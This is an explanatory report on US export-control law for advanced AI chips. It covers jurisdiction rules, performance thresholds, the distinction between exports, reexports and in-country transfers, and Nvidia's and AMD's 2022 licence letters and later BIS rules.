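# Licensing the development and in-country transfer of AI chips, and how it differs from banning their sale

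## Exports, reexports, in-country transfers and what an export licence permits

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides on licence applications together with other government departments. BIS also writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

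The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require permission for certain movements of chips and of the knowledge needed to design them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can permit one movement while refusing another, so the controls work differently from a ban on selling chips to China, as journalists commonly describe them. In August 2022, BIS required Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, to get a licence before sending its H100 chip to China. Within days, it allowed the company the movements it needed to continue developing the H100.

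A hypothetical American company has a new chip much like the H100. Its engineers work in California and Shanghai, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes the chips. Over a year, the company sends design files from California to Shanghai. It also ships test boards carrying early chips from Taiwan to its laboratory in Shenzhen, which hands one board to a local contractor. The company then sells finished chips to a Chinese cloud company, which rents out computing power. US law treats each step as a separate legal event, and permission for one step does not cover the next.

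### Which chips fall under US rules

BIS has authority only over items "subject to the EAR". According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include everything in the United States, even goods in transit to another country, and everything of US origin, wherever it is. Published information and research results that scientists intend to publish are not subject to the EAR. A journal article on chip architecture therefore needs no licence, but a company's unpublished circuit layout may need one.

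The example company's chips are made in Taiwan, so US origin alone does not determine whether US export controls apply to them. Two further rules extend US authority to foreign-made goods.

Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR when it goes to most countries, including China, if controlled US components make up more than 25 per cent of its value. The limit is 10 per cent for a few destinations under heavier embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. A $100,000 server built in Taiwan and shipped to Shanghai would be subject to the EAR if it contained $30,000 of controlled US components, but not if it contained $20,000, unless another rule applied. For some products, including certain chip-making machines, BIS sets the limit at zero.

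For AI chips the foreign direct product rule matters more, because it depends on how the chip was made rather than on the value of its parts. The version for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, has two conditions. The chip must meet the control list's performance description of an AI chip. It must also either be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to US rules, such as chip-design software, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is the direct product of American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Advanced chip factories depend on American machines and design tools, so practically every leading AI chip meets the second condition. A chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and ships to Shenzhen can therefore be under US jurisdiction even if it never entered the United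 States. The rule also covers technology that a company headquartered in China has developed for producing a chip, if that technology is the direct product of the listed American software or technology.

A chip can fall under US export jurisdiction without needing a licence. BIS warns against confusing jurisdiction with the licence requirement, and recent chip rules have changed the two separately. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In a correction the next month, BIS (2025) restated that the most powerful chips needed a licence for every destination. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a November 2026 rule formally removed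 most of it. That rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule but limited the general licence requirement to three groups of countries and five other countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

One of the three groups is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The chip rules usually add Macau. The buyer's ownership can matter as well as its address, since a supplier needs a licence to ship to a company headquartered in China, even to its offices elsewhere. An H100-class chip shipped from Taiwan to a French company with no Chinese parent is subject to the EAR but ordinarily needs no licence, while the same chip shipped to Shenzhen needs one.

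### How the control list identifies an AI chip

BIS sorts sensitive items into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, October 2023) rewrote the chip entry into simpler paragraphs. It also added matching ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries, so that the AI controls would still cover a server already classified for another feature, such as encryption.

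The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, at which the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. This calculation makes up the great majority of the computation in AI models. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. An engineer can therefore apply the formula by multiplying the data sheet's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.

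The version of the H100 that Nvidia makes for large servers peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by 8 gives about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800 in paragraph 3A090.a. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, based on the chip skipping calculations where a number is zero. BIS counts only "dense" operations, which are performed without skipping any.

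Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit rate, but the score is about 15,800 in both cases (989 × 16 for 16-bit). If the scores differ between precisions, the highest one counts.

A buyer could still try to get around a speed limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips, so BIS also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of the entry, lists TPP thresholds of 2,400 and 1,600 as well as 4,800. At the two lower thresholds, whether a chip is covered depends on its density. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls under paragraph 3A090.a if its density is at least 5.92. The H100, at roughly 814 square millimetres,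 has a density of about 19, though its speed alone puts it in the entry. Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres.

A separate entry, 3E001, covers technology for developing or producing the chips in 3A090, including the example company's design files.

### Exports and deemed exports

BIS defines an export in section 734.13 as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes email. When the company sends its design files from California to Shanghai, it exports controlled technology to China, even though the files go to its own employees and no chip exists yet.

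Sending or storing technology is not an export if it is protected by strong end-to-end encryption and the sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. A company can therefore send encrypted files over the internet, even if they pass through Chinese networks. This does not help the Shanghai office, which needs readable files on its own machines. If the company keeps the files in California and sends only a password, knowing that this will lead to a release of the technology, it needs the same authorisation as for sending the technology itself.

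BIS uses the term "release" for passing knowledge to someone, whether through conversation, through writing, or by letting them inspect an item closely enough to learn the technology from it. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer from a company's Shanghai office, a Chinese citizen, visits California and reads the design files on a colleague's screen, the company has exported technology to China even though nothing has left the building. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons for this purpose. An engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

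Object code, the form of software that a machine runs and a person cannot readily read, is outside the deemed export definition.

### Reexports

A reexport happens when someone ships an item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) from one foreign country to another. The company's test boards, sent from Taiwan to Shenzhen, meet this definition in section 734.14 even if their chips have never been in America, because the foreign direct product rule makes those chips subject to the EAR. BIS sometimes calls such a shipment an "export from abroad" and generally treats it like a reexport.

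BIS treats the shipment as a reexport to China whatever its route, even if the boards change planes in Singapore. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS treats Taiwan and China as separate destinations but counts Hong Kong as part of China. A board that goes from a Hong Kong warehouse to a Shenzhen laboratory has therefore stayed within one country.

If the Taiwanese manufacturer shows the controlled design to a Chinese citizen on its staff in Taiwan, the rules treat this as a reexport of the technology to China, called a deemed reexport. BIS makes several exclusions for foreign companies with international workforces. The simplest applies when the company is authorised to hold the technology and the employee's home country could have received it from the United States without a licence.

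### In-country transfers

Section 734.16 defines a transfer within a foreign country as "a change in end use or end user" of an item there. If the Shenzhen laboratory hands a board to a contractor on the next street, that is an in-country transfer because the board has a new end user. Switching the board from testing the design to running a paid service for customers is also an in-country transfer, even if the laboratory keeps the board, because the end use has changed.

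BIS added the reference to end use in 2016. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it reported that four commenters had objected to this as a new control over events that exporters might neither know about nor influence. BIS conceded that the old definition had not mentioned end use explicitly, but replied that officials approve a licence based on the use described in the application and might have refused a different use in the same country. It added that the foreign party may be the one who has to get authorisation for a later change. This only partly addressed the commenters' concern, because the American company still depends on the conduct of the people it supplies.

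Moving a board between two of the company's own sites in China may not count as an in-country transfer. If the same legal entity goes on using the board for the same tests, neither the user nor the use has changed. But many multinationals operate in China through several subsidiaries, and this reasoning may not cover moves between them. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations*, a proposal that followed a presidential directive of January 2008, addressed firms that had to seek authorisation for transfers between their branches or subsidiaries in one foreign country. BIS said the paperwork delayed product development and proposed a standing permission for companies with approved internal controls. The proposal predates the present definition of an in-country transfer, but it shows that BIS did not treat several companies as one user just because they had the same owner. A licence can also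 require an item to stay at a named site, in which case moving it may breach the licence even if no transfer has occurred.

The definition has one express exception, in section 734.18(a)(3). People in the same foreign country may share technology and software if none of them is a "foreign person" and the material does not reach a foreign person or anyone barred from receiving it. Two American engineers in Shanghai can exchange the design files under this exception, but it no longer applies once a Chinese colleague opens them. The exception does not cover hardware, so it cannot be used for the board. BIS added it in 2016 to keep its definitions in line with the State Department's rules on arms.

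### The sale to a cloud company

The company needs permission to deliver the chips, but signing a contract of sale is not in itself an export, a reexport or a transfer. The type of delivery depends on where the chips start. It is an export if they ship from a warehouse in California and a reexport if they ship from the factory in Taiwan, which is the usual route. If the company sells surplus chips that its Shenzhen laboratory already holds, the delivery is an in-country transfer, because the cloud company is a new user and runs the chips for a new purpose.

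Renting out a chip's computing power does not fit easily into any of these definitions, because the chip stays where it is. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the agency's position to a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position for large data centres serving Chinese companies.

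### Development and production

The EAR divide the making of a product into stages, and where one stage ends matters a great deal. "Development" means everything before serial production. Examples in Part 772 of the regulations include design research and analysis, layouts, the assembly and testing of prototypes, pilot production schemes, and the process of turning design data into a product. "Production" covers the later stages, including product engineering, manufacture, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.

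Testing can be either development or production, depending on whether the design has gone into serial manufacture. An engineer who runs an early chip on a board in Shenzhen to find errors in the design is doing development, while a technician who checks finished chips from a production run before they go to customers is doing production, even though the equipment and the building might be the same. BIS also counts the packaging and testing of integrated circuits as production elsewhere in the EAR.

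The cloud company operates the chips rather than developing them. Permission to move boards and files for development would therefore cover the design work in Shanghai and the tests in Shenzhen, but not the sale to the cloud company, even if the chip in its server were identical to the one on the test bench. The contractor's work may well be development, but the contractor is a different user, so the permission would have to extend to it.

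### Licence requirements and the forms of permission

A licence requirement means that a given movement may not happen without authorisation. It can apply because of the item's control list entry and destination country, because of the end use, such as work on a supercomputer in China, or because of who the recipient is. BIS can also impose a requirement on a single company by sending it what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

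BIS issues an individual licence in response to an application, and the licence is deliberately narrow. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations as of August 2026, an applicant for the most powerful AI chips must attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The applicant must also state the shipment's combined TPP, which would be about 15.8 million for 1,000 chips as fast as the H100. Federal law allows BIS to inspect the recipient abroad before granting a licence and to verify after delivery that the goods are where they should be.

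The licence also restricts what happens to the goods afterwards. In 2016 BIS published the standard first condition on its licences, which forbids any reexport or in-country transfer of the items unless the same licence covers the later movement, another approval or a licence exception authorises it, or the new destination, user and use need no licence. A licence to send test boards to the Shenzhen laboratory would therefore not let the laboratory pass one to the contractor, unless the application had named the contractor or the laboratory had another legal basis for the transfer.

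Under a licence exception, a standing permission in the EAR, any company that meets the conditions can proceed without applying for a licence for each deal. Two exceptions, NAC and ACA, apply to certain less sensitive advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) separated them by event and destination. A company must notify BIS before it uses NAC to export or reexport these chips to China. ACA covers transfers within China and requires no notification, so a company with a board containing one of these chips already in China can hand it to a contractor in Shenzhen without notifying BIS. Neither exception covers data-centre chips that meet paragraph 3A090.a, so the example company could not use either.

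A general licence likewise needs no individual application, but BIS issues it for a defined purpose and often for a limited time. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which introduced the chip controls, included a temporary general licence that let certain foreign and American companies keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test products for customers outside China.

BIS can also approve a foreign company in advance as a "validated end-user", which allows it to receive specified items under one general authorisation instead of many separate licences. Any exporter can use that authorisation to supply the company, within its terms. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described an extension of the scheme to data centres, in which the host country's government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe there.

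### Review policy, and what people mean by a ban

Officials judge licence applications according to a review policy. Under case-by-case review they weigh each application on its facts, while under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Press reports of a ban on chip sales to China have usually referred to a licence requirement combined with a presumption of denial.

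The distinction matters because BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. It did so in January 2026 for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still needed a licence for every shipment of these chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gave Nvidia's H200 as an example. The H200 has the same peak calculating speed as the H100, and so a TPP of about 15,800, but more and faster memory. The change took effect on the day of publication, without prior public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

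The new policy also depended on the legal event, as the table shows for a chip of the H200's class.

| Movement of the chip | Legal event | Review policy from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States to a user in China | Export | Case by case, if the applicant supplies the required certifications |
| From Taiwan to a user in China | Reexport | Presumption of denial |
| From one user in China to another | In-country transfer | Presumption of denial |
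| From the United States to a Chinese-headquartered company's site in a third country | Export | Presumption of denial |

A company that wanted the milder treatment for chips made in Taiwan therefore had to bring them to the United States and export them from there. This allowed the American authorities to inspect the chips, and the rule required an independent laboratory in the United States to test samples before each shipment left. If the example company shipped chips to a Chinese customer from Taiwan, its licence application could face a presumption of denial, while shipping them to the same customer from the United States could mean a review without that presumption.

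A presumption of denial is weaker than a ban in that it allows for approvals, but it also deters some companies from applying. BIS expected the January 2026 change to case-by-case review to add about 100 licence applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal. Counting refused applications would therefore understate how much trade a presumption of denial prevents.

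## August and September 2022: sales of the H100 stopped, its development permitted

On Friday 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export its two fastest AI chips, the A100 and the H100, to China. Nvidia made this public the following Wednesday in a Form 8-K, the report that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to disclose important events to investors. In a second filing on Thursday 1 September, Nvidia said the government had authorised the "exports, reexports, and in-country transfers" it needed to continue developing the H100. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell the chip to Chinese customers.

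### The letter of 26 August

Nvidia had sold the A100 since 2020. It had announced the chip's successor, the H100, earlier in 2022 but had not yet begun to ship it. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022) reproduces much of the first filing. The licence requirement covered the A100, the H100, the A100X (a card that joins an A100 to a network processor) and any system containing an A100 or H100, such as Nvidia's DGX servers. It applied to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, where Nvidia had already stopped selling.

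The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that roughly equalled or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because companies train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips constantly pass results to each other. Since a chip had to reach both thresholds to be covered, Nvidia could design one that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sell it in China without a licence.

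The filing also said that Nvidia needed a licence "to export technology to support or develop covered products", which would include sending design files for the H100 to its own engineers in China. Nvidia warned that it might not finish the H100 on time, might be unable to support existing A100 customers, and might have to move some operations out of China. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2022) added that such a move could be costly and slow, and could disrupt its research and its distribution of products. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) noted that Nvidia's many manufacturing partners in China also needed sample chips to finish the products built around the H100.

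The government said it imposed the requirement because someone in China or Russia might use the chips for a "military end use" or divert them to a "military end user". The requirement also covered Chinese internet companies with no known military work, because officials were concerned about where the chips might go after the sale. In The National's *US permits Nvidia to export tech to develop AI chip* (2022), Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, interpreted the move as aimed specifically at sales for military use, while other experts expected it to affect almost any major company running public clouds or advanced AI training in China. The wording of the filing supports the broader reading, since the requirement applied to "any future export" of the two chips to China.

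Nvidia's revenue forecast for the quarter, given to investors two days before the letter, included about $400 million of possible sales to China that might now need a licence. That was roughly a tenth of its data-centre revenue in the previous quarter. Nvidia would lose the full $400 million only if customers refused substitutes and the government refused or delayed licences. According to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, sales of alternative products in China largely made up for the lost sales.

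### What the permission of 1 September covered

Nvidia reported in its first filing that it was seeking exemptions for its internal development and support work. The US government answered within about a day. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) quotes the second filing, in which Nvidia described three permitted activities.

| Permitted activity | Chips named | Movements named | End date given |
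|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing development | H100 | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers | None |
| Supporting US customers | A100 | Exports | 1 March 2023 |
| Filling orders and handling logistics through Nvidia's Hong Kong facility | A100 and H100 | Not specified | 1 September 2023 |

The first clause allowed H100 samples to move between Nvidia's offices, its manufacturers in Taiwan and the people working on the chip in China. It presumably covered design files and test results too, since the letter had restricted technology as well as hardware. The movements had to be "needed" for development, so ten samples for a test bench would easily qualify, but a thousand chips for a cloud company's data centre would not. The clause named only the H100, so Nvidia would have needed further permission to develop a later chip that exceeded the letter's thresholds.

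It is less clear how much the clause covered. Tom's Hardware took it to include servers built around the H100. That is plausible, because partners in China would have been testing boards and servers as well as bare chips, but Nvidia's summary mentions only "H100 integrated circuits". Nvidia also did not explain whether "development" had its regulatory meaning, under which development ends when serial production begins. The definition soon mattered because, according to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia started shipping the H100 during its third fiscal quarter, which ended in October 2022. If the licence used the regulatory definition, much of the testing done in China after shipments began would have counted as production, and the clause would not have covered it.

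**Support for US customers.** Helping American customers probably required exports to China because some of the support work took place there. Tom's Hardware gives repairs as an example. If an A100 fails in a data centre in Ohio and the owner's supplier sends it to a workshop in Shenzhen, that shipment is an export to China, even though the American customer still owns the chip. Returning the chip needs no US export licence, because it is entering the United States.

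The second clause did not cover Chinese owners of A100s. They could keep using the chips they had, but Nvidia needed a separate licence to send them replacements or controlled technology for fixing faults. The clause did not mention support for the H100 either.

Nvidia stored a substantial share of its products in Hong Kong and distributed them from there. Because the letter counted Hong Kong as part of China, Nvidia needed a licence to bring A100s into its own warehouse, even if the customer was in Germany. The third clause lifted this requirement for a year. The letter applied only to China and Russia, so it did not restrict sending the chips on to Germany, but Nvidia still needed a licence to deliver them to a customer in Shenzhen.

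Unlike the other two, this clause covered finished chips for paying customers, probably in much larger numbers than the development samples. Those chips were in China while they waited for shipment, and the United States relied on Nvidia to control its warehouse and send each order to a permitted buyer.

Sales to Chinese customers still required a licence. In February 2024, nearly eighteen months after the letter, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress acknowledged that the government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted chips to China (Fortune, 2024). By contrast, officials had approved the development work within a week of the letter. Nvidia may have applied for few sales licences, so Kress's statement does not show that the government refused many applications.

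### Why the permission named three kinds of movement

Nvidia described the original requirement as one on exports, but the development clause also named reexports and in-country transfers. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler identified section 744.21 of the EAR as the legal basis for the letter, and its *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use that section to require a licence for all three. BIS notes in an interim rule that the statute behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the President to control the same three activities.

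Chip development can involve an export, a reexport and an in-country transfer within a few days. For example, an engineer in California emails a revised test plan to Shanghai (the export), the manufacturer in Taiwan sends new samples there (the reexport), and the Shanghai office gives one sample to a nearby company that designs server boards (the in-country transfer).

If the permission had covered only exports, Nvidia could have sent the test plan but might not have been able to ship the samples from Taiwan. If it had covered exports and reexports, the samples could have reached Shanghai, but the office could not have passed one to the board company. Nvidia would then have had to do all the testing in its own Chinese office or apply for a licence each time a partner needed a chip.

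The reexport step was legally less certain in 2022 than it is now, because BIS did not introduce its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips until October of that year. Before then, a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China came under US rules only if it met an older test, such as the *de minimis* rule on American components. Nvidia did not say in its summary which test applied to the H100. By getting reexports written into the permission, the company avoided having to settle this before each shipment.

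### The missing end date

Nvidia gave end dates for the support work and the Hong Kong facility, but none for development. Several published accounts nevertheless gave or implied one for development. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia could continue its H100 projects in China for "7 – 12 months", apparently counting to the dates in the other two clauses, although the support clause ran for six months. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Nvidia could carry out the development exports through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023, which merges two separate sentences of the filing. Global Trade Alert's *Government relaxes the export restriction of NVIDIA chips to China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the same date as the end of the whole permission.

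The China Daily headline *Nvidia gets US nod to export key chip H100* (Ma, 2022) could also mislead readers into thinking that Nvidia was free to sell the H100 in China. The article itself quoted the narrower wording about development.

Nvidia's summary gives no expiry date for the permission, but the licence may have contained one, since BIS licences ordinarily last four years. Neither the government nor Nvidia has published the licence, and US law keeps such documents confidential unless the government decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Outsiders therefore do not know which companies in China could receive samples, how many chips Nvidia could send them, or whether Nvidia had to bring the samples back or destroy them when testing ended.

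By May 2023, Nvidia had moved some of its testing, validation and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong. The permission gave it time to move at least those operations.

### AMD's letter

The US government also told Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's closest American rival in AI chips, to stop shipping some of its chips to China. In Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022), a spokesman said that new licence requirements prevented AMD from shipping its MI250 to China, but that it believed its older MI100 was unaffected. In its report for the quarter to September 2022, AMD said the requirements covered both the MI250 and the faster MI250X, and applied to Russia as well as China.

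AMD's view of the MI100 fits a threshold set near the A100's performance. On the total processing performance (TPP) measure that BIS later adopted, the A100 scores about 5,000, the MI250 about 5,800, and the MI100 about 3,000.

AMD expected no material effect on its business. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*, it sold relatively few chips of this kind, and most went into supercomputers in the United States and Europe.

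There is no public evidence that AMD received a permission like Nvidia's. The National reported that the company did not respond to reporters' questions, and in the passage on export controls in its quarterly report, AMD mentioned the licence requirement but no permission. AMD may have needed one less urgently, because the MI250 was already on the market, whereas Nvidia received its letter before the H100 was finished. But AMD warned in the same passage that export controls could keep its research teams outside the United States from carrying out their product plans on time. If its letter covered future chips as Nvidia's did, AMD would have faced the same difficulty with its next design.

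### Regulating by letter

Both companies had received an is-informed letter. Under section 744.21, BIS can send one when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for, or diverted to, military purposes in certain countries, which in 2022 were Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not have to be on the control list. Once informed, a company must get a licence before making the shipments described in the letter.

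BIS also sends companies milder notices. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several, including "red flag" letters and "supplier list" letters about particular foreign parties. Depending on the notice, the recipient may have to investigate warning signs about a customer, apply for a licence, or both.

The main advantage of an is-informed letter is speed. BIS stopped Nvidia's shipments six weeks before it published general chip controls on 7 October 2022. BIS can make a public rule effective immediately, without asking for comments, but it must still write a definition that works for every company and every chip, whereas in a letter it can name the A100 and the H100. A letter also gives customers less warning, and so less time to stock up.

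Its precision also helped with the permission, because BIS knew which company it had restricted and could ask that company what its engineers needed. To write an equivalent exception into a public rule, officials would have had to anticipate how dozens of chip designers organised their work and how each might abuse the exception.

But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A server manufacturer that had already bought A100s could still ship them to China unless it had received its own letter from BIS or knew of a military use that triggered the general rules. Another chip designer could sell an equally powerful chip. Nvidia warned in its quarterly report that the requirement might have a "disproportionate impact" on it and help competitors that were not subject to the same restrictions. It added that the licensing process would slow its sales, make them less certain and encourage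 Chinese customers to look for other suppliers, even if the government granted the licences.

The complaint became more common as BIS sent more letters. In September 2022 Lowenstein Sandler described the letters as a rarely used tool. A year later a lawyer named Fischer told a defence industry conference that BIS was increasingly using them to restrict emerging technologies before its own regulations did. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported Fischer's objections that the letters restricted items not on the control list and did not treat companies equally.

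BIS does not publish the letters or the permissions it grants, so the public depends on the recipients to disclose them. Nvidia disclosed its letter because $400 million of its forecast was in doubt and investors needed to know. AMD, which expected little effect on its revenue, confirmed its letter through a spokesman. A privately owned company might have disclosed nothing. Nvidia announced its permission one day after a filing that had alarmed investors, but a company that had never disclosed its letter would have had little reason to announce a permission, and its competitors might not have known that BIS was willing to grant one.

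## October 2022 to 2024: general rules for designing and making controlled chips in China

On 7 October 2022, six weeks after its letter to Nvidia, BIS released a rule that required every company to get a licence before sending the most powerful AI chips, computers containing them, or related software and technology to China. BIS also issued a temporary general licence for assembling, testing and distributing controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere. This is closer to what it had allowed at Nvidia's Hong Kong facility than to Nvidia's permission to develop the H100, which BIS did not extend to other companies.

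### The October 2022 licence requirement

The license requirement for chips took effect on 21 October and applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers to or within China. BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications. It offered case-by-case review only for chip-making items going to users in China headquartered in the United States or in certain friendly countries, such as Japan. As written, the rule applied the same presumption of denial to an American company that wanted to send design files for an H100-class chip to its own engineers in Shanghai as to one that wanted to sell finished chips to a Chinese cloud company.

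A few licence exceptions remained, the most useful of which allowed repairs, replacement parts and software updates for equipment that had reached China lawfully. These exceptions helped Chinese owners of older chips, whereas Nvidia's September permission had covered support only for American customers. Companies could not use the exceptions for a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 million billion calculations per second at 64-bit precision, or twice that at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet.

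BIS also required a licence for some technology leaving China. If a company headquartered in China used American software to design a chip covered by 3A090, it needed a US licence to send the production files to a foundry abroad. BIS said it imposed the requirement because chips designed by Chinese companies had previously been used to support China's military modernisation. The EAR also forbade anyone, including the foundry, to keep working with technology that had left China without a required licence. This requirement applied only to technology developed by companies headquartered in China, so it did not cover an American company with a design office in Shanghai.

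BIS expected the new chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year, out of 1,700 for the whole rule. A year later it reported that it had received fewer than it estimated, but did not explain why. Some companies may not have applied because they expected a refusal. Others had started selling chips that fell just outside the rule.

### The temporary general licence of 2022

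The general licence in BIS's General Order No. 4 ran from 21 October 2022 to 7 April 2023. It allowed companies to export, reexport and transfer controlled chips, computers and related technology to or within China for "integration, assembly (mounting), inspection, testing, quality assurance, and distribution". Companies headquartered in Country Group D:1, D:5 or E, which together include China, Vietnam, Russia and Iran, could not use it.

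An American company could therefore ship chips from Taiwan to its plant in Suzhou, have workers there mount them on boards and test them, and send the boards to a customer in Germany. It could not sell the boards to a user in China, involve a company on the Entity List (the US government's list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements), or ignore a known military use. Before each shipment to China, it had to record the recipient's name, full address and headquarters location.

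The permitted activities closely match the EAR's definition of production rather than development, so they do not include design research or circuit layout. A company could plausibly have relied on the word "testing" to test a prototype in Shenzhen, but it would have struggled to justify a team in Shanghai that laid out the circuits. That work needed an individual licence, such as the one Nvidia had obtained in September.

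BIS wrote that the general licence was meant to avoid disrupting supply chains. It also asked companies to describe what they were doing to reduce their dependence on China, which suggests that it saw the licence partly as a way to give them time to move this work elsewhere. Any company still doing this work in China after 7 April 2023 had to apply for individual licences under the ordinary review policy.

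### Deemed exports and Chinese engineers in the United States

The licence requirement for chips and their technology in section 742.6 of the EAR does not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports. BIS included this exclusion in October 2022 and kept it when it rewrote the section a year later.

A chip company in California could therefore show the circuit layout of a controlled chip to a Chinese citizen on its staff without applying for a licence under this section, and a foundry in Taiwan could do the same. But if the Californian company emailed the layout to that engineer during a family visit to Shanghai, this would be an ordinary export to China and would need a licence. For chip designers, the new control depended on where an engineer worked rather than on citizenship. Companies that could not send designs to China could still bring Chinese engineers to the United States if immigration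 rules allowed it.

The exclusion was incomplete at first. One commenter pointed out that the control-list entry for computer technology, 4E001, also carried an older national security control. Read literally, that control required licences for deemed exports to citizens of every country except Canada, including for technology used to develop servers containing the new chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that it had not intended this and removed the older control from that technology.

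BIS was unsure whether to keep the exclusion. In the same rule, it asked companies what would happen if they needed licences for deemed exports, how they protected their technology, and how much foreign employees contributed to American technological leadership. An employee who learns a design in California can later take a job in China, and a company's internal safeguards may do little to stop that person from using what they remember. Requiring licences would have reduced this risk but made it harder for American companies to employ foreign chip designers.

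### The new chip thresholds of October 2023

The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on an early form of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept the calculating speed of the A100 and H100 but slowed their connections, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS concluded that some chips the rule did not cover could train AI models nearly as well as those it did.

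On 17 October 2023 BIS announced new thresholds, effective a month later, which dropped the condition on connection speed and combined total processing performance (TPP) with performance density. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the products that now needed a licence, along with the A100, H100, L40, L40S and RTX 4090.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
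| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Nvidia's L40 data-centre chip has a TPP of about 2,900 and a density of about 4.8, so it falls under 3A090.b. The RTX 4090 is mainly a gaming card, but its TPP of about 5,300 puts it under 3A090.a.

BIS created the NAC licence exception for chips like these two. A company had to give BIS 25 days' notice before exporting them to China, and BIS could refuse. The company also needed a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. Chip designers could therefore use the exception to send samples of a less powerful chip to a partner in China without a sale. But it covered only chips, computers and some software, not the technology in entry 3E001, so designers still needed a licence to send design files. BIS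 expected about 3,000 notifications a year under NAC, compared with 200 additional licence applications under the rest of the rule.

### More countries, and a test based on headquarters

BIS extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in the friendlier groups A:5 and A:6. The additions included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS had put many of these countries in the D groups over national security or missile technology concerns, but its main worry now was that companies would divert chips through them to China. It therefore set a presumption of approval for most applications for the added countries, and kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries.

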